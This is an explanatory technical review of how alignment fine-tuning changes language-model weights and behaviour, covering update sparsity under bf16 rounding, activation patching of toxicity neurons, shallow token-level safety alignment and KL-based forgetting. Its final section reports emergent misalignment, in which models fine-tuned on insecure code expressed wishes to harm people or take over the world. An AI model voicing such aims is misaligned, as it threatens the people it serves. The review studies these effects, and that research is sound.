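Rounding may be why the normalisation weights appear unchanged. They normally start pretraining at 1, and a weight still near 1 would need hundreds of steps in one direction to reach a different bf16 value.

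Whether small steps add up depends on the training software. Training usually uses mixed precision, which keeps a second copy of the weights in FP32, a 32-bit format with about seven significant digits. Each step changes the FP32 copy, and the software rounds this copy to bf16 whenever it runs the model. Small steps can therefore add up until the rounded value changes. If the software updates the bf16 weights directly, it rounds each small step away, and the next step starts from the same value.

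Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, measured how many weights changed at each training step, with the aim of sending updates between computers without sending the whole model. They trained five models with between 0.5 and 7 billion weights on mathematics problems, using GRPO at a learning rate of $3 \times 10^{-6}$ for 400 steps. At each step, about 99% of the gradients were nonzero, but about 99% of the bf16 weights did not change. The typical weight was between 0.01 and 0.018, so a single update was far too small to change its bf16 value. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) also reports that about 99% of bf16 weights were unchanged, even though nearly all the FP32 weights had changed.

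The 99% figure is for a single step, so it isn't comparable with the 81.4% that Mukherjee and colleagues found for a whole DPO stage. Multiplying the single-step change by the number of steps doesn't give the total change either. If about 1% of the weights changed at each step and they were always different weights, roughly 8% would have changed after eight steps, but Miahi and Belilovsky found less than 2%. Many of the changes must therefore have affected the same weights again or reversed earlier changes, as expected for weights close to a rounding boundary.

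The fixed tolerance of 0.00001 can also miss real changes in small bf16 weights. Near 0.0005, adjacent bf16 values are about 0.0000038 apart. If training moves such a weight by two steps, or 0.0000076, the weight changes by about 1.5% but still falls within the tolerance and is counted as unchanged. This can happen only to weights smaller than about 0.002, because above that size a single step exceeds the tolerance.

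Zhu and colleagues use a relative rule instead. Two weights count as the same if

$$|w_{\text{after}} - w_{\text{before}}| \le 0.001 \times \max(|w_{\text{after}}|, |w_{\text{before}}|)$$

Except for numbers extremely close to zero, different bf16 values are always at least 0.39% apart, so two of them can pass this test only if they are identical. An analyst comparing two bf16 files can therefore simply test for equality. By this rule, reinforcement learning left between 36% and 92% of the weights unchanged in the models examined, and SFT left between 0.6% and 18.8%. Reinforcement learning still left more weights unchanged than SFT, but its lowest figure is much lower than 68.5%.

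Part of the difference comes from the choice of models, but some checkpoints have results under both rules. Wu and colleagues applied the fixed tolerance to two models that Zhu and colleagues had also measured. Mukherjee and colleagues repeated their count with a tolerance of 0.00000001, which is practically a test of equality.

| Model and training method | Unchanged, tolerance of 0.00001 | Unchanged, exact or nearly exact rule |
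|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B, DPO | 81.4% | 76.0% |
| Tulu 3 70B, DPO | 95.2% | 87.6% |
| Eurus 7B, KTO (learns from single answers marked good or bad) | 96.0% | 71.8% |
| Math-Shepherd Mistral 7B, PPO | 80.8% | 52.5% |
| DeepSeek Math 7B, GRPO | 68.5% | 68.1% |
| DeepScaleR 1.5B, GRPO | 77.4% (Wu and colleagues) | 53.8% (Zhu and colleagues) |
| DeepCoder 1.5B, GRPO | 70.3% (Wu and colleagues) | 45.5% (Zhu and colleagues) |

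The fixed tolerance makes hardly any difference for DeepSeek Math, but in the Mistral model it counts more than a quarter of all the weights as unchanged when they did change. This means no single correction will convert between figures measured with the tolerance and figures measured under the strict rule. The Tulu rows are the most useful for alignment training. Even under the strict rule, DPO left about three quarters of the smaller Tulu model's weights unchanged.

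### Do separate runs change the same weights?

Mukherjee and colleagues trained the Tulu SFT model with DPO twice, changing only the random seed. Each run changed 36.7% of the weights. If the two sets were unrelated, 36.7% of the weights that changed in the first run would also have changed in the second. The actual overlap was 60.5%. (Both runs were less sparse than the published Tulu DPO model, which started from the same checkpoint, so the training settings clearly matter.)

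They also compared a DPO model with one trained by PRIME, an on-policy method that rewards individual steps of reasoning. Both runs started from the same model but used different data, seeds and algorithms. The DPO run changed fewer weights, and 59.1% of those also changed under PRIME, compared with the 23.0% expected by chance.

Zhu and colleagues found a similar pattern in five reinforcement learning runs that started from the same 1.5B model. For each pair of runs, they took the weights that had changed in at least one run and calculated the share that had changed in both. In one layer, this share was 55% to 60%, depending on the matrix, compared with 37% to 47% expected by chance. The changed weights also formed stripes along certain rows or columns.

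Some of this overlap probably comes from rounding. Runs from the same checkpoint start with the same small weights, and those are the easiest to move to a different bf16 value. Zhu and colleagues found more small weights among the changed ones than expected by chance. A better baseline would use random weights similar in size to the changed ones. The overlap might still exceed that baseline, but probably by less.

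Two training runs can change the same weights in different directions. Wu and colleagues compared the updates of two reinforcement learning runs layer by layer and found them almost orthogonal, so the direction of one update is nearly useless for predicting the direction of the other. Combining two such models by standard methods, such as averaging their weights, lowered accuracy on school mathematics problems, while combining two SFT models raised it.

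Mukherjee and colleagues also tested whether the unchanged weights had any role in training. They went back to the starting model, froze every weight that had ended up unchanged, and repeated the run on the same data. The new model scored slightly higher than the fully trained one, averaging 41.9% against 40.3% on the DPO test tasks and 72.2% against 69.8% on mathematics with PRIME. The two models also shared 94.0% of their weights for DPO and 90.5% for PRIME. However, most weights hardly move in either run, and if about 80% match the starting model anyway, much of this agreement is expected. The test scores are stronger evidence that training can work without updating the frozen weights.

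### Why so many weights stay the same

Mukherjee and colleagues think many weights stay unchanged mainly because the model is trained on text it would be likely to write itself. SFT on a model's own correct answers left 91.2% of the weights unchanged, far more than ordinary SFT. DPO on outside data, without first running SFT on similar text, left only 6.8% unchanged in a Llama model and about 7% in Zephyr. The KL penalty made little difference, since GRPO left 69.8% of the weights unchanged with it and 68.8% without it.

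This fits the earlier point that tokens to which the model already assigns high probability produce weaker gradients. But many of the comparisons use published checkpoints, which differ in learning rate and number of steps as well as data. A better test would change only the source of the text.

Miahi and Belilovsky emphasise the learning rate more. Gradients in their runs were almost never zero, so a lack of gradients can't explain the unchanged weights. They also used the Adam optimiser, which rescales updates so that a weight with a small but steady gradient moves about as far as one with a large gradient. Whether a step is big enough to survive rounding therefore depends mostly on the learning rate. Their training became unstable at rates above about $5 \times 10^{-6}$, which would explain why reinforcement learning tends to use rates at which few changes show.

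Two kinds of experiment support this. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, most of the sparsity disappeared. According to Miahi and Belilovsky, Shenfeld and colleagues found that it also disappears when training runs entirely in FP32. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) provides some evidence for preference training too, from DPO on a Llama model with about a billion weights. When the software updated bf16 weights directly, the share that changed grew with the learning rate, whereas FP32 updates could change every weight.

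A rough calculation suggests how much the training settings alone could explain. If each step in the SFT and PPO runs described earlier from *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* moved a weight by the learning rate in a random direction, the typical distance would grow with the square root of the number of steps, reaching about 0.00016 for SFT and 0.00002 for PPO. A weight near 0.02 needs to move 0.00006 to show a change, so most such weights would change under SFT and few under PPO, even if both used the same text.

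Zhu and colleagues accept that rounding hides small changes but argue that it can't fully explain the unchanged weights, because the FP32 copy accumulates those changes. After over 3,000 steps of reinforcement learning, 38.4% of the weights in one of their models were still unchanged. At a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, that many steps in one direction would move a weight by 0.003, or about 25 gaps between representable values for a weight near 0.02. For many weights, the steps must have been much smaller than the learning rate or have mostly cancelled out.

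Their own explanation, the three-gate theory, has three parts:

1. **The KL anchor limits the size of each step.** In on-policy training, the model shifts probability among answers it already gives, so its output probabilities change only slightly at each step. This doesn't require a KL penalty, because PPO-style clipping has a similar effect. For a small step, the change in the weights is at most about $\sqrt{2K/\mu}$, where $K$ is the KL divergence of the step and $\mu$ is the model's lowest sensitivity to the weight changes that training makes. Reducing $K$ to a quarter halves the limit.
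2. **The model's geometry decides where the step goes.** A pretrained matrix has some directions in which a tiny change alters the output a lot. A step that can alter the output only slightly has to go mostly into the other directions.
3. **Precision hides the smallest changes.** Weights that received only tiny changes round back to their old bf16 values, so the update looks sparse.

The first part explains why removing the KL penalty made so little difference to sparsity. The limit isn't very tight, though, because if the output hardly responds to some changes in the weights, $\mu$ is close to zero and the weights could move a long way.

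Zhu and colleagues tested whether the locations of the changed weights depend on how the pretrained matrix is arranged. They rotated some attention matrices in a model so that the changes cancelled out and the model computed exactly what it had before. They then trained it and compared the changed weights with those from a run on the original model. The overlap fell to chance in the altered layers and stayed high in the others, which is good evidence that the arrangement matters. But a rotation also changes which individual weights are small, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the matrix's geometry from the simpler effect of rounding.

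Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng (2026), in *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher*, return to the role of on-policy text. For each weight $i$, they calculate how sensitive the probabilities of the model's own answers are to that weight:

$$F_i = \mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\frac{\partial \ln \pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\partial \theta_i}\Big)^2\Big]$$

This quantity is called the diagonal Fisher information. They prove that the average gradient on a weight can't exceed $\sqrt{F_i}$ times a factor that depends on the reward or the training text. They also explain why $F_i$ is often small. After "She drank a cup of", both "tea" and "coffee" are likely. A weight that makes the model favour drinks in general raises both scores together, which hardly changes their relative probabilities.

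In a test on a 1.7B model, the weights with the highest $F_i$ were selected before training and all others were frozen. Reinforcement learning on 0.1% of the weights produced 85% of the improvement in mathematics that training all of them did, and reinforcement learning on 5% produced 99%.

A small average gradient doesn't necessarily mean a small update, however, because Adam rescales it. The total change in a weight probably depends on how steady its gradient is. If the average gradient is small compared with the random variation between batches, successive steps will point in different directions and mostly cancel. That would connect low sensitivity to unchanged weights, but the experiments don't test it directly.

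The role of rounding is now fairly clear, since sparsity largely disappears at higher precision or a higher learning rate. It is still unclear why so many changes are small enough to be lost in rounding, and how much on-policy text, the geometry of the pretrained model and a low learning rate each contribute. It is also unclear how far the newer findings apply to alignment training, because Zhu and colleagues and Miahi and Belilovsky mainly studied reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, not human preferences. Zhu and colleagues did examine the direction of the changes in DPO and SimPO models, but didn't include those models in their sparsity figures.

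### What a sparsity figure measures

A sparsity figure is the share of stored numbers that are the same in two checkpoints. It depends on the number format and the rule for deciding whether two numbers match, so a published figure should come with both, along with the exact checkpoints and preferably the size of the update. Readers can use the figure to confirm that two checkpoints differ or to check a developer's claim to have frozen certain layers. If every weight is identical, any difference in behaviour comes from something else, such as the system prompt, the sampling settings or the software that runs the model.

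The share of unchanged weights doesn't reliably show how a model was trained. Reinforcement learning usually leaves more weights unchanged than SFT, but Wu and colleagues found one SFT model with 60.4% unchanged and one reinforcement learning model with 46.5%. The share also doesn't measure how much a model's behaviour has changed. The experiment by Zhang and colleagues shows that training one weight in a thousand can produce most of the gain in a skill. Forgetting and shifts in output probabilities need to be measured separately.

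A weight that is identical in both bf16 checkpoints may still have changed during training. In mixed precision, its FP32 copy may have moved almost far enough to round to a different bf16 value. This doesn't affect people using the bf16 model, which computes with the same number as before. But if the developer continues training from the FP32 copy, a few more steps may be enough to change the bf16 weight. The released bf16 file doesn't include the change in the FP32 copy, so the same extra training from that file could produce a slightly different model.

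## Where in the model the changes take effect

Comparing two checkpoints shows which weights changed, but not which of those changes alter what the model writes. Thousands of changed weights in a layer may have almost no effect on the model's output if the changes cancel out or only affect directions that later layers hardly use. A layer whose weights did not change can still behave very differently, because earlier layers now give it different input. To find out where a change takes effect, researchers look at activations, the numbers a model computes while it processes a particular text.

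### Activation patching

Activation patching copies activations from one model into another and measures how the output changes. It suits a comparison of a model before and after alignment training, because the two versions have the same layers and vectors of the same size. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Run both models on the same prompts and score the behaviour of interest, such as how toxic the text is.
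2. Save the aligned model's activations at the place under test, for example the output of layer 8.
3. Run the original model again, but replace its activations at that place with the saved ones. The remaining layers continue as usual, with the original weights.
4. Compare the new score with the two scores from the first step.

Suppose the toxicity score is 0.50 for the original model and 0.20 for the aligned one, and patching one layer lowers the original model's score to 0.44. The patch has reproduced 0.06 of the 0.30 difference, or 20%. The percentages for different layers don't have to add up to 100, because one layer's effect can depend on what another layer does.

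Researchers can also patch in the other direction, from the original model into the aligned one. This tests whether the new behaviour depends on the change at one place, whereas the forward patch tests whether that change is enough to produce the behaviour.

The result depends heavily on which activations the researchers copy. At each token position, every layer adds its output to a vector called the residual stream. After layer 8, this vector includes the output of every layer so far, so copying it also transfers the effects of weight changes in layer 1. Copying a single neuron's activation transfers far less.

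### How DPO makes a model less toxic

The most detailed evidence comes from experiments on toxic language. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) used DPO to train GPT-2 medium, a small, now very old 24-layer model. For each prompt, the preferred text was GPT-2's own continuation, and the rejected text came from GPT-2 with its activations pushed towards toxicity. On 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, the average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208 after training.

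Their explanation treats each MLP as a collection of neurons. Neuron $i$ has a key vector $\mathbf{k}_i$, which determines when it is active, and a value vector $\mathbf{v}_i$, which it adds to the residual stream $\mathbf{x}$:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_i m_i \mathbf{v}_i, \qquad m_i = f(\mathbf{k}_i \cdot \mathbf{x})$$

The function $f$ keeps large positive inputs almost unchanged and shrinks negative ones to nearly zero. Lee and colleagues used about 560,000 labelled comments to find a direction in the residual stream that separates toxic text from harmless text. They then picked the 128 value vectors closest to that direction, many of which made swear words or insults more likely.

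DPO left those value vectors almost unchanged, but the neurons became less active because the residual stream reaching them had shifted. Suppose $\mathbf{k}_i \cdot \mathbf{x}$ was 2 before training. In GPT-2, $f$ turns this into 1.95, so the neuron adds nearly twice its value vector. If training shifts $\mathbf{x}$ so that the product is −0.5, $f$ gives −0.15, and the neuron adds only −0.15 times its value vector.

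The residual stream's shift away from the toxic region came from small changes to many value vectors in earlier layers. These vectors had mostly moved in the opposite direction to the shift, but most of their neurons were inactive on these prompts, with activations slightly below zero. Multiplying a change by a small negative number reverses it, so each of these neurons pushed the residual stream slightly in the direction of the shift.

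Lee and colleagues describe the weights as barely changed, because every set of weights they compared had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its counterpart. This leaves more room for change than it seems to. For two vectors of equal length $L$ and a cosine similarity of 0.99, the length of the difference is

$$L\sqrt{2 - 2 \times 0.99} \approx 0.14L$$

A similarity of 0.99 is therefore compatible with a change of about 14% of the vector's length. At 0.9999, the change would be about 1.4%. (Lee and colleagues also report an average norm difference below 0.00001. If this means the length of the difference between the vectors, the actual changes were far smaller than 14%.)

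Even tiny changes can add up if they point the same way. A layer of GPT-2 medium has 4,096 MLP neurons. If each one shifts the residual stream by 0.001 in the same direction, the total is about 4.1. If the directions are random, the total is typically about 0.06.

To check whether the toxic vectors still worked after DPO, Lee and colleagues multiplied the key vectors of seven toxic neurons in the trained model by ten. The toxicity score rose to 0.458, slightly above its level before DPO, and the model predicted ordinary text as well as it had before the scaling. Training had therefore left the means of producing toxic text in place. But the test doesn't show that toxicity fell because those neurons became less active, since amplifying them tenfold might produce toxic text whatever DPO had changed elsewhere.

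Yang and colleagues used activation patching to test whether DPO reduces toxicity mainly by lowering the activations of toxic neurons. In GPT-2 medium and three newer models, they took the 256 neurons whose value vectors were closest to the toxic direction in each original model, and set their activations to the averages measured after DPO. If lower activations were the main cause, this should have removed most of the toxicity.

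| Model | Toxicity before DPO | After DPO | Original model, 256 toxic neurons patched | Share of DPO's effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 23.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 16.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 3.1% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 2.5% |

Toxic neurons explain between 2.5% and 24% of DPO's effect, with the largest share in GPT-2, the model on which the explanation was based. Yang and colleagues found that the rest came from small shifts in activation across all the MLP neurons. Between 52% and 58% of the neurons moved the model's internal state away from the toxic direction, while the others moved it closer. These opposing shifts partly cancelled, and the net effect was a drop in toxicity.

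Many of the neurons that moved the state away from toxicity had value vectors pointing in the opposite direction to toxicity, and their activations rose. When Yang and colleagues patched all the neurons that reduced toxicity, the toxicity score fell further than under DPO in GPT-2 and Mistral. In Llama and Gemma, the patch reproduced about 85% and 94% of DPO's effect. The patch could outperform DPO because it left out every neuron that had moved the state toward toxicity. Its size is more informative, since it covered roughly half of all the MLP neurons in each model.

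The reduction was strongest in the later layers, but Yang and colleagues point out that this pattern may be exaggerated because they found the toxic direction in the last layer. A single direction is also a crude measure of toxicity. When Yang and colleagues used three directions in GPT-2, a neuron could reduce toxicity along one and increase it along another. The experiment also patched only MLP neurons, so it provides little evidence about what the attention matrices contributed.

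### Do the middle layers matter most?

Chaudhury (2025), in *Alignment Is Localized*, argues that the effect of preference training is concentrated in a few middle layers. He compared Meta's Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16 layers, with the instruction-tuned version that Meta released. For 80 pairs of answers from an Anthropic preference dataset, he measured how strongly the base model favoured the preferred answer:

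$$\Delta = \ln p(y_w \mid x) - \ln p(y_l \mid x)$$

He then copied the tuned model's activations into the base model one layer at a time. $\Delta$ rose most when he patched the middle layers, especially layer 8. Patching with random noise or with the base model's own activations had almost no effect. At layer 9, copying only the four strongest directions in the tuned activations worked as well as copying all of them.

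This result is weak evidence that the important weight changes are in layer 8. If the patch replaced the whole residual stream, as the paper's description suggests, it also carried over the effects of every earlier layer. Layer 8 may be where enough changes have accumulated for the base model's later layers to respond to them.

Two of Chaudhury's other results also fit poorly with a bottleneck at layer 8. Copying the base model's activations into the tuned model hardly changed its preferences. He takes this as evidence that alignment information flows in one direction, but it may only mean that the tuned model doesn't depend on any single layer. He also used a regression to predict the gain from how far apart the two models' activations were at each layer. Layer 8 was the only layer with a nonzero coefficient, but the coefficient was negative, so a larger difference there went with a smaller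 gain. (The paper is also unclear about the training it studied. The text describes the tuned model as a product of SFT, while a figure labels it DPO.)

A much larger study, *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments* (Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues, 2025), covers 1,070 models trained by SFT from 12 base models with roughly 7 billion weights each. The weights changed most in the upper layers, but the size of the change about 60% of the way from input to output best predicted benchmark gains. That is around layer 19 in a 32-layer model, a relative depth close to that of Chaudhury's layer 8.

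At about the same depth, SFT began to increase the intrinsic dimensionality of the activations, which is roughly the number of independent directions needed to describe them. That makes a real change in the middle layers more plausible, but a correlation can't show that the change caused the gains, since something else, such as the choice of training data, could affect both. A more direct test would be to restore the base weights in only the middle layers and check whether the gains disappear. The benchmarks covered subjects such as mathematics, coding and general knowledge, so the pattern may not hold for refusals or other safety behaviour.

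The study of merged models by Wu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning made updates of about the same size at every depth between the token embeddings and the final output matrix. This agrees with the even spread of changed weights described earlier. The study reports that most updates occur in the "intermediate layers", but it uses that term for all the layers in this range, so the finding does not add support for the middle layers in particular. The models had learned mathematics and coding, not human preferences.

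Some layers can matter more than others even when the changes are spread evenly, and which layers matter may depend on the behaviour. In *OI-Bench*, Liou, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with PPO to ignore misleading instructions inserted as an extra answer option in multiple-choice questions. Training reduced the model's attention to that option mainly in the deep layers.

The findings about neurons and layers are also compatible. Patching the residual stream at one layer can have a strong effect even if thousands of small changes in earlier layers produced that effect. Yang and colleagues provide better evidence about how widely the effect is spread, because they patched smaller parts of four models and compared the results with the full effect of training. But they tested only toxicity, so another behaviour could still depend on a few layers.

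### Where in the answer the effect appears

The effect of alignment training also varies along the answer. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared the base and chat versions of Llama-2-7B, and did the same for Gemma-7B. They took 330 harmful requests and used a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 Turbo to write a harmful answer to each. At each position $k$ in these answers, they gave both versions the request and the answer so far, and calculated how much their predictions for the next token differed:

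$$\mathrm{KL}_k = \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{aligned}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k}) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\big)$$

In both pairs of models, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later. Suppose, as a simplified example, that the aligned model begins with a refusal 95% of the time and the base model 10% of the time. Counting only refusal and non-refusal, the KL divergence is about 2.0. If the models later assign probabilities of 60% and 55% to a particular next word, and we count only whether that word comes next, the divergence is about 0.005.

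The measurement compares the aligned and base models' predictions over the course of a harmful answer that the aligned model would rarely begin by itself. The predictions are much closer once the answer is under way than at its start. The measurement doesn't show which layers produce the early difference.

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation based on the tendency of language models to continue an answer the way it began. Even a base model is likely to continue refusing after "I cannot help with", so training has little left to correct. Tokens that are already likely receive only a weak training signal in SFT, so most of the signal falls on the opening words. The paper derives a similar concentration on early tokens for DPO.

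Later work shows that this pattern depends on how the model is trained. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares standard DPO with a version that presents the training data in stages. It measures how strongly each method suppressed the tokens of unsafe answers in three models. Between positions 20 and 100, the average suppression was 3.3 for standard DPO and 9.0 for the staged version.

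Training a model to reason about safety before it answers can also spread the effect across the whole response. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) used reinforcement learning to do this, and found that divergence from the base model stayed high throughout responses to safety prompts and very low on general ones.

The measured divergence also depends on the comparison model. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model that writes an assessment before it commits to a decision. Compared with an unaligned model that also writes an assessment first, its divergence was spread over the assessment, peaked near the decision and then faded. Both of these models differed sharply from the base model from the first token onwards, because the base model starts answering immediately. Divergence from a base model therefore includes changes in format as well as in safety. The same applies to the chat models that Qi and colleagues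 measured, which had also learned to follow instructions and hold a conversation.

*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) provides another sign of this mixture. It examines tokens that the base model gives a higher probability than the aligned model does. The most frequent were punctuation, formatting and other structural tokens, not harmful words. The paper treats tokens with this difference as signs of incomplete alignment, but some must exist whenever two models' predictions differ, because each model's probabilities add up to one.

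A model's activations can still distinguish harmful from harmless text where the difference in predictions is small. In *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), researchers inserted the tokens that normally introduce an assistant's reply partway through an answer and examined the activations there. Harmful and harmless answers became easier to tell apart as the answers got longer, and the activations at the inserted tokens separated them much more clearly than those in the answer itself. Alignment training may not have created this signal, though, since a base model could also learn to distinguish harmful text.

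### Which models the evidence covers

The best-supported finding about how widely the changes spread is that DPO reduces toxicity through small shifts across a model's MLP neurons. The evidence comes from four models with 355 million to 8 billion weights. Researchers had trained them specifically to produce less abusive text, a much narrower aim than fully aligning a commercial assistant.

The evidence that the changes take effect in the middle layers is weaker. The only patching evidence comes from one pair of models with about a billion weights, and the larger study of SFT is correlational. Neither study shows that changes outside the middle layers are harmless.

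There is good evidence that the effect of alignment fine-tuning is concentrated in the first few tokens of a response for the Llama-2 and Gemma chat models that Qi and colleagues tested. This may not hold for current reasoning models, which often write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. The newer training methods can extend the effect much further into a response, but the measurements mostly come from researchers testing their own methods, so they show that a deeper effect is possible but not that it is common.

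None of these experiments used the largest commercial models. Patching requires access to a model's activations, and comparing the model before and after alignment also requires the earlier checkpoint. Outsiders usually have neither for a closed model, so only its developer could repeat the experiments.

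## Whether a small weight change means a small safety change

After a round of DPO, a developer might conclude that the new checkpoint should be about as safe as the old one and needs only a few spot checks. The developer's reasons might be that most of the weights are unchanged, the others have moved only slightly, and models keep their old skills better after reinforcement learning than after SFT.

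The claim about skills has good evidence behind it. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) trained Llama and Qwen chat models with up to 8 billion weights on one task at a time, then measured how much accuracy they lost on other tasks. The SFT models imitated correct answers from a larger Llama model, while the GRPO models learned from their own answers. The table shows the results for the two larger models in percentage points. A negative loss is a slight improvement.

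| Model | New task | SFT: gain | SFT: loss elsewhere | GRPO: gain | GRPO: loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | General knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Following instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | General knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
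| Qwen 2.5 7B | Arithmetic puzzles | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

The loss elsewhere is an average over five tasks, two of which are safety datasets (WildJailbreak and WildGuardTest). Chen and colleagues don't list the safety results separately, so a loss of 3.4 points could mean that accuracy fell by 17 points on one safety dataset and stayed the same on the other four tasks.

The developer's argument also combines findings about different training methods. Chen and colleagues used only verifiable rewards for reinforcement learning, and they credit the retention to on-policy data, which DPO normally doesn't use. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) tested SimPO, a close relative of DPO, on answers from other models and found that it caused about as much forgetting as SFT. Yet the published SimPO model described earlier kept most of its weights unchanged. The two SimPO results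 come from different models and data, but a developer using DPO can't assume that a sparse update comes with the retention seen in on-policy reinforcement learning.

### Why the size of a change isn't enough

Like the neuron shifts in GPT-2 described earlier, changes to single weights can add up or cancel. A matrix computes each of its output numbers by multiplying every input by a weight and adding up the results. If training changes the weights by $\Delta w_i$, the output changes by

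$$\Delta y = \sum_i \Delta w_i \, x_i$$

Suppose there are 4,096 weights, each weight moves by 0.00001, and every input is either 1 or −1. If each change has the same sign as its input, all the terms add up:

$$4{,}096 \times 0.00001 \approx 0.041$$

If the signs are random, the typical change is

$$\sqrt{4{,}096} \times 0.00001 \approx 0.0006$$

The first update changes the output 64 times as much as the second, although both alter the same number of weights by the same amount. If the weights are about 0.001 in size, with random signs, the output before training was typically about 0.064. Changing every weight by 1% then alters the output by about 64% in the first case and about 1% in the second, random case. Under the tolerance that Mukherjee and colleagues used, all 4,096 weights would count as unchanged in both cases.

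Training tends to produce weight changes that line up with the inputs. The gradient on a weight is its input multiplied by an error signal from the output, so each step follows the pattern of the inputs in the batch. How much the step affects the output on another prompt depends on how similar that prompt's activations are to those in the batch. If 55% of the inputs on that prompt have signs that match the update and 45% have opposite signs, the output moves by about 0.004, which is still more than six times the random case.

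A shift of 0.04 in one number is small, but thousands of such numbers feed into the score of the first token in an answer. If a model is equally likely to start with a refusal or with help, and training raises the score for helping by 1, the probability that it starts with help rises from 50% to 73%. The rest of the answer usually follows from how it starts.

Large weight changes can also have no effect at all, as with the attention matrices that Zhu and colleagues rotated.

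### KL divergence predicts forgetting better than weight changes

Shenfeld and colleagues looked for a measurement that would predict forgetting whichever training method a developer used. The best one was

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \tau}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_0(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid x)\big)\big]$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the model before fine-tuning, $\pi$ is the model afterwards, and $\tau$ is the set of prompts for the new task. A developer can estimate the KL divergence from $\pi_0$ to $\pi$ by sampling answers from the old model and averaging how much log-probability they lose under the new one. An answer whose log-probability falls from −40 to −43 contributes 3. The calculation needs no data from the old tasks.

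Most of the comparison comes from a toy experiment. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits as even or odd and to classify pictures of clothing. They then trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an even image, so the network could solve the task in many ways. They ran each method about 500 times and fitted a curve to the results for each measurement. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in forgetting that the curve accounts for.

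| Measurement | $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| KL divergence, old model to new | 0.96 |
| KL divergence, new model to old | 0.93 |
| Weight change, scaled by sensitivity (Fisher information) | 0.58 |
| Weight change, largest effect in any direction (spectral norm) | 0.58 |
| Weight change, sum of absolute sizes | 0.34 |
| Activation change (two measures) | 0.52 and 0.55 |

Some runs changed the weights a lot without much forgetting, while others caused a good deal of forgetting with only small changes. Update sparsity has no score because it disappeared in FP32 training while performance stayed the same.

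Another experiment tested whether keeping KL divergence low could make SFT forget less. If the network gave an image of an even digit a 60% chance of being a 4, 20% of being a 2 and 20% of being a 7, the closest correct answer would drop the 7 and keep the other two in proportion, at 75% and 25%. SFT on labels chosen this way forgot even less than reinforcement learning. Ordinary SFT labels, such as 0 for every even digit, forced a much bigger change in the network's predictions.

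The evidence from language models is thinner. Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and found an $R^2$ of 0.71 between KL divergence and forgetting. They report figures for weight changes only for the toy task. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52 between KL divergence and forgetting, so a straight line would account for about 27% of the variation. In their one-billion-weight Llama model, GRPO on arithmetic puzzles reached a KL divergence of 70.6 with no loss on other tasks, while SFT on following instructions reached 61.1 and lost 26.2 points. Pooling different tasks probably weakens the correlation, because typical divergence may be far higher on one task than on another. But a developer with a single KL figure would also need to know what counts as high for their task.

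*RL's Razor* barely measured safety. Its six benchmarks for language models tested common sense, knowledge, instruction following, programming and, in TruthfulQA, whether a model repeats popular falsehoods. None tested refusals, jailbreaks or deception. The results are a good reason not to rely on weight counts, but they don't show that a model with a low KL divergence has kept its safety behaviour.

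### Narrow training can change behaviour broadly

A small update can also give a model tendencies it didn't show before. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then sometimes expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world when asked unrelated questions, which the researchers called emergent misalignment. A version trained on secure code did not do this. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the rate of misaligned answers was 20% on eight questions chosen because they showed interesting behaviour, but 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance, which is the fairer estimate.

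These experiments trained models on deliberately bad answers, whereas alignment training uses answers that the developer wants. Emergent misalignment shows that narrow training can change a model's behavior in unrelated areas, but it gives no estimate of how often RLHF or DPO does so.

A comparison by Schreiber and Goldstein suggests that weight changes of similar size can affect safety very differently. They trained each of 12 open models on insecure code and, as a control, on secure code, with the same size of LoRA adapter and the same amount of data. The two updates were probably similar in size, but in DeepSeek-V3.1, a model with 671 billion weights, the insecure version scored 3.1 points lower than the secure version on a ten-point alignment scale in one run and 4.4 points lower in another. When asked to complete a sentence about being betrayed by someone they trusted, the secure version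 wrote about ending the friendship, while the insecure version wrote about going after the person with a gun.

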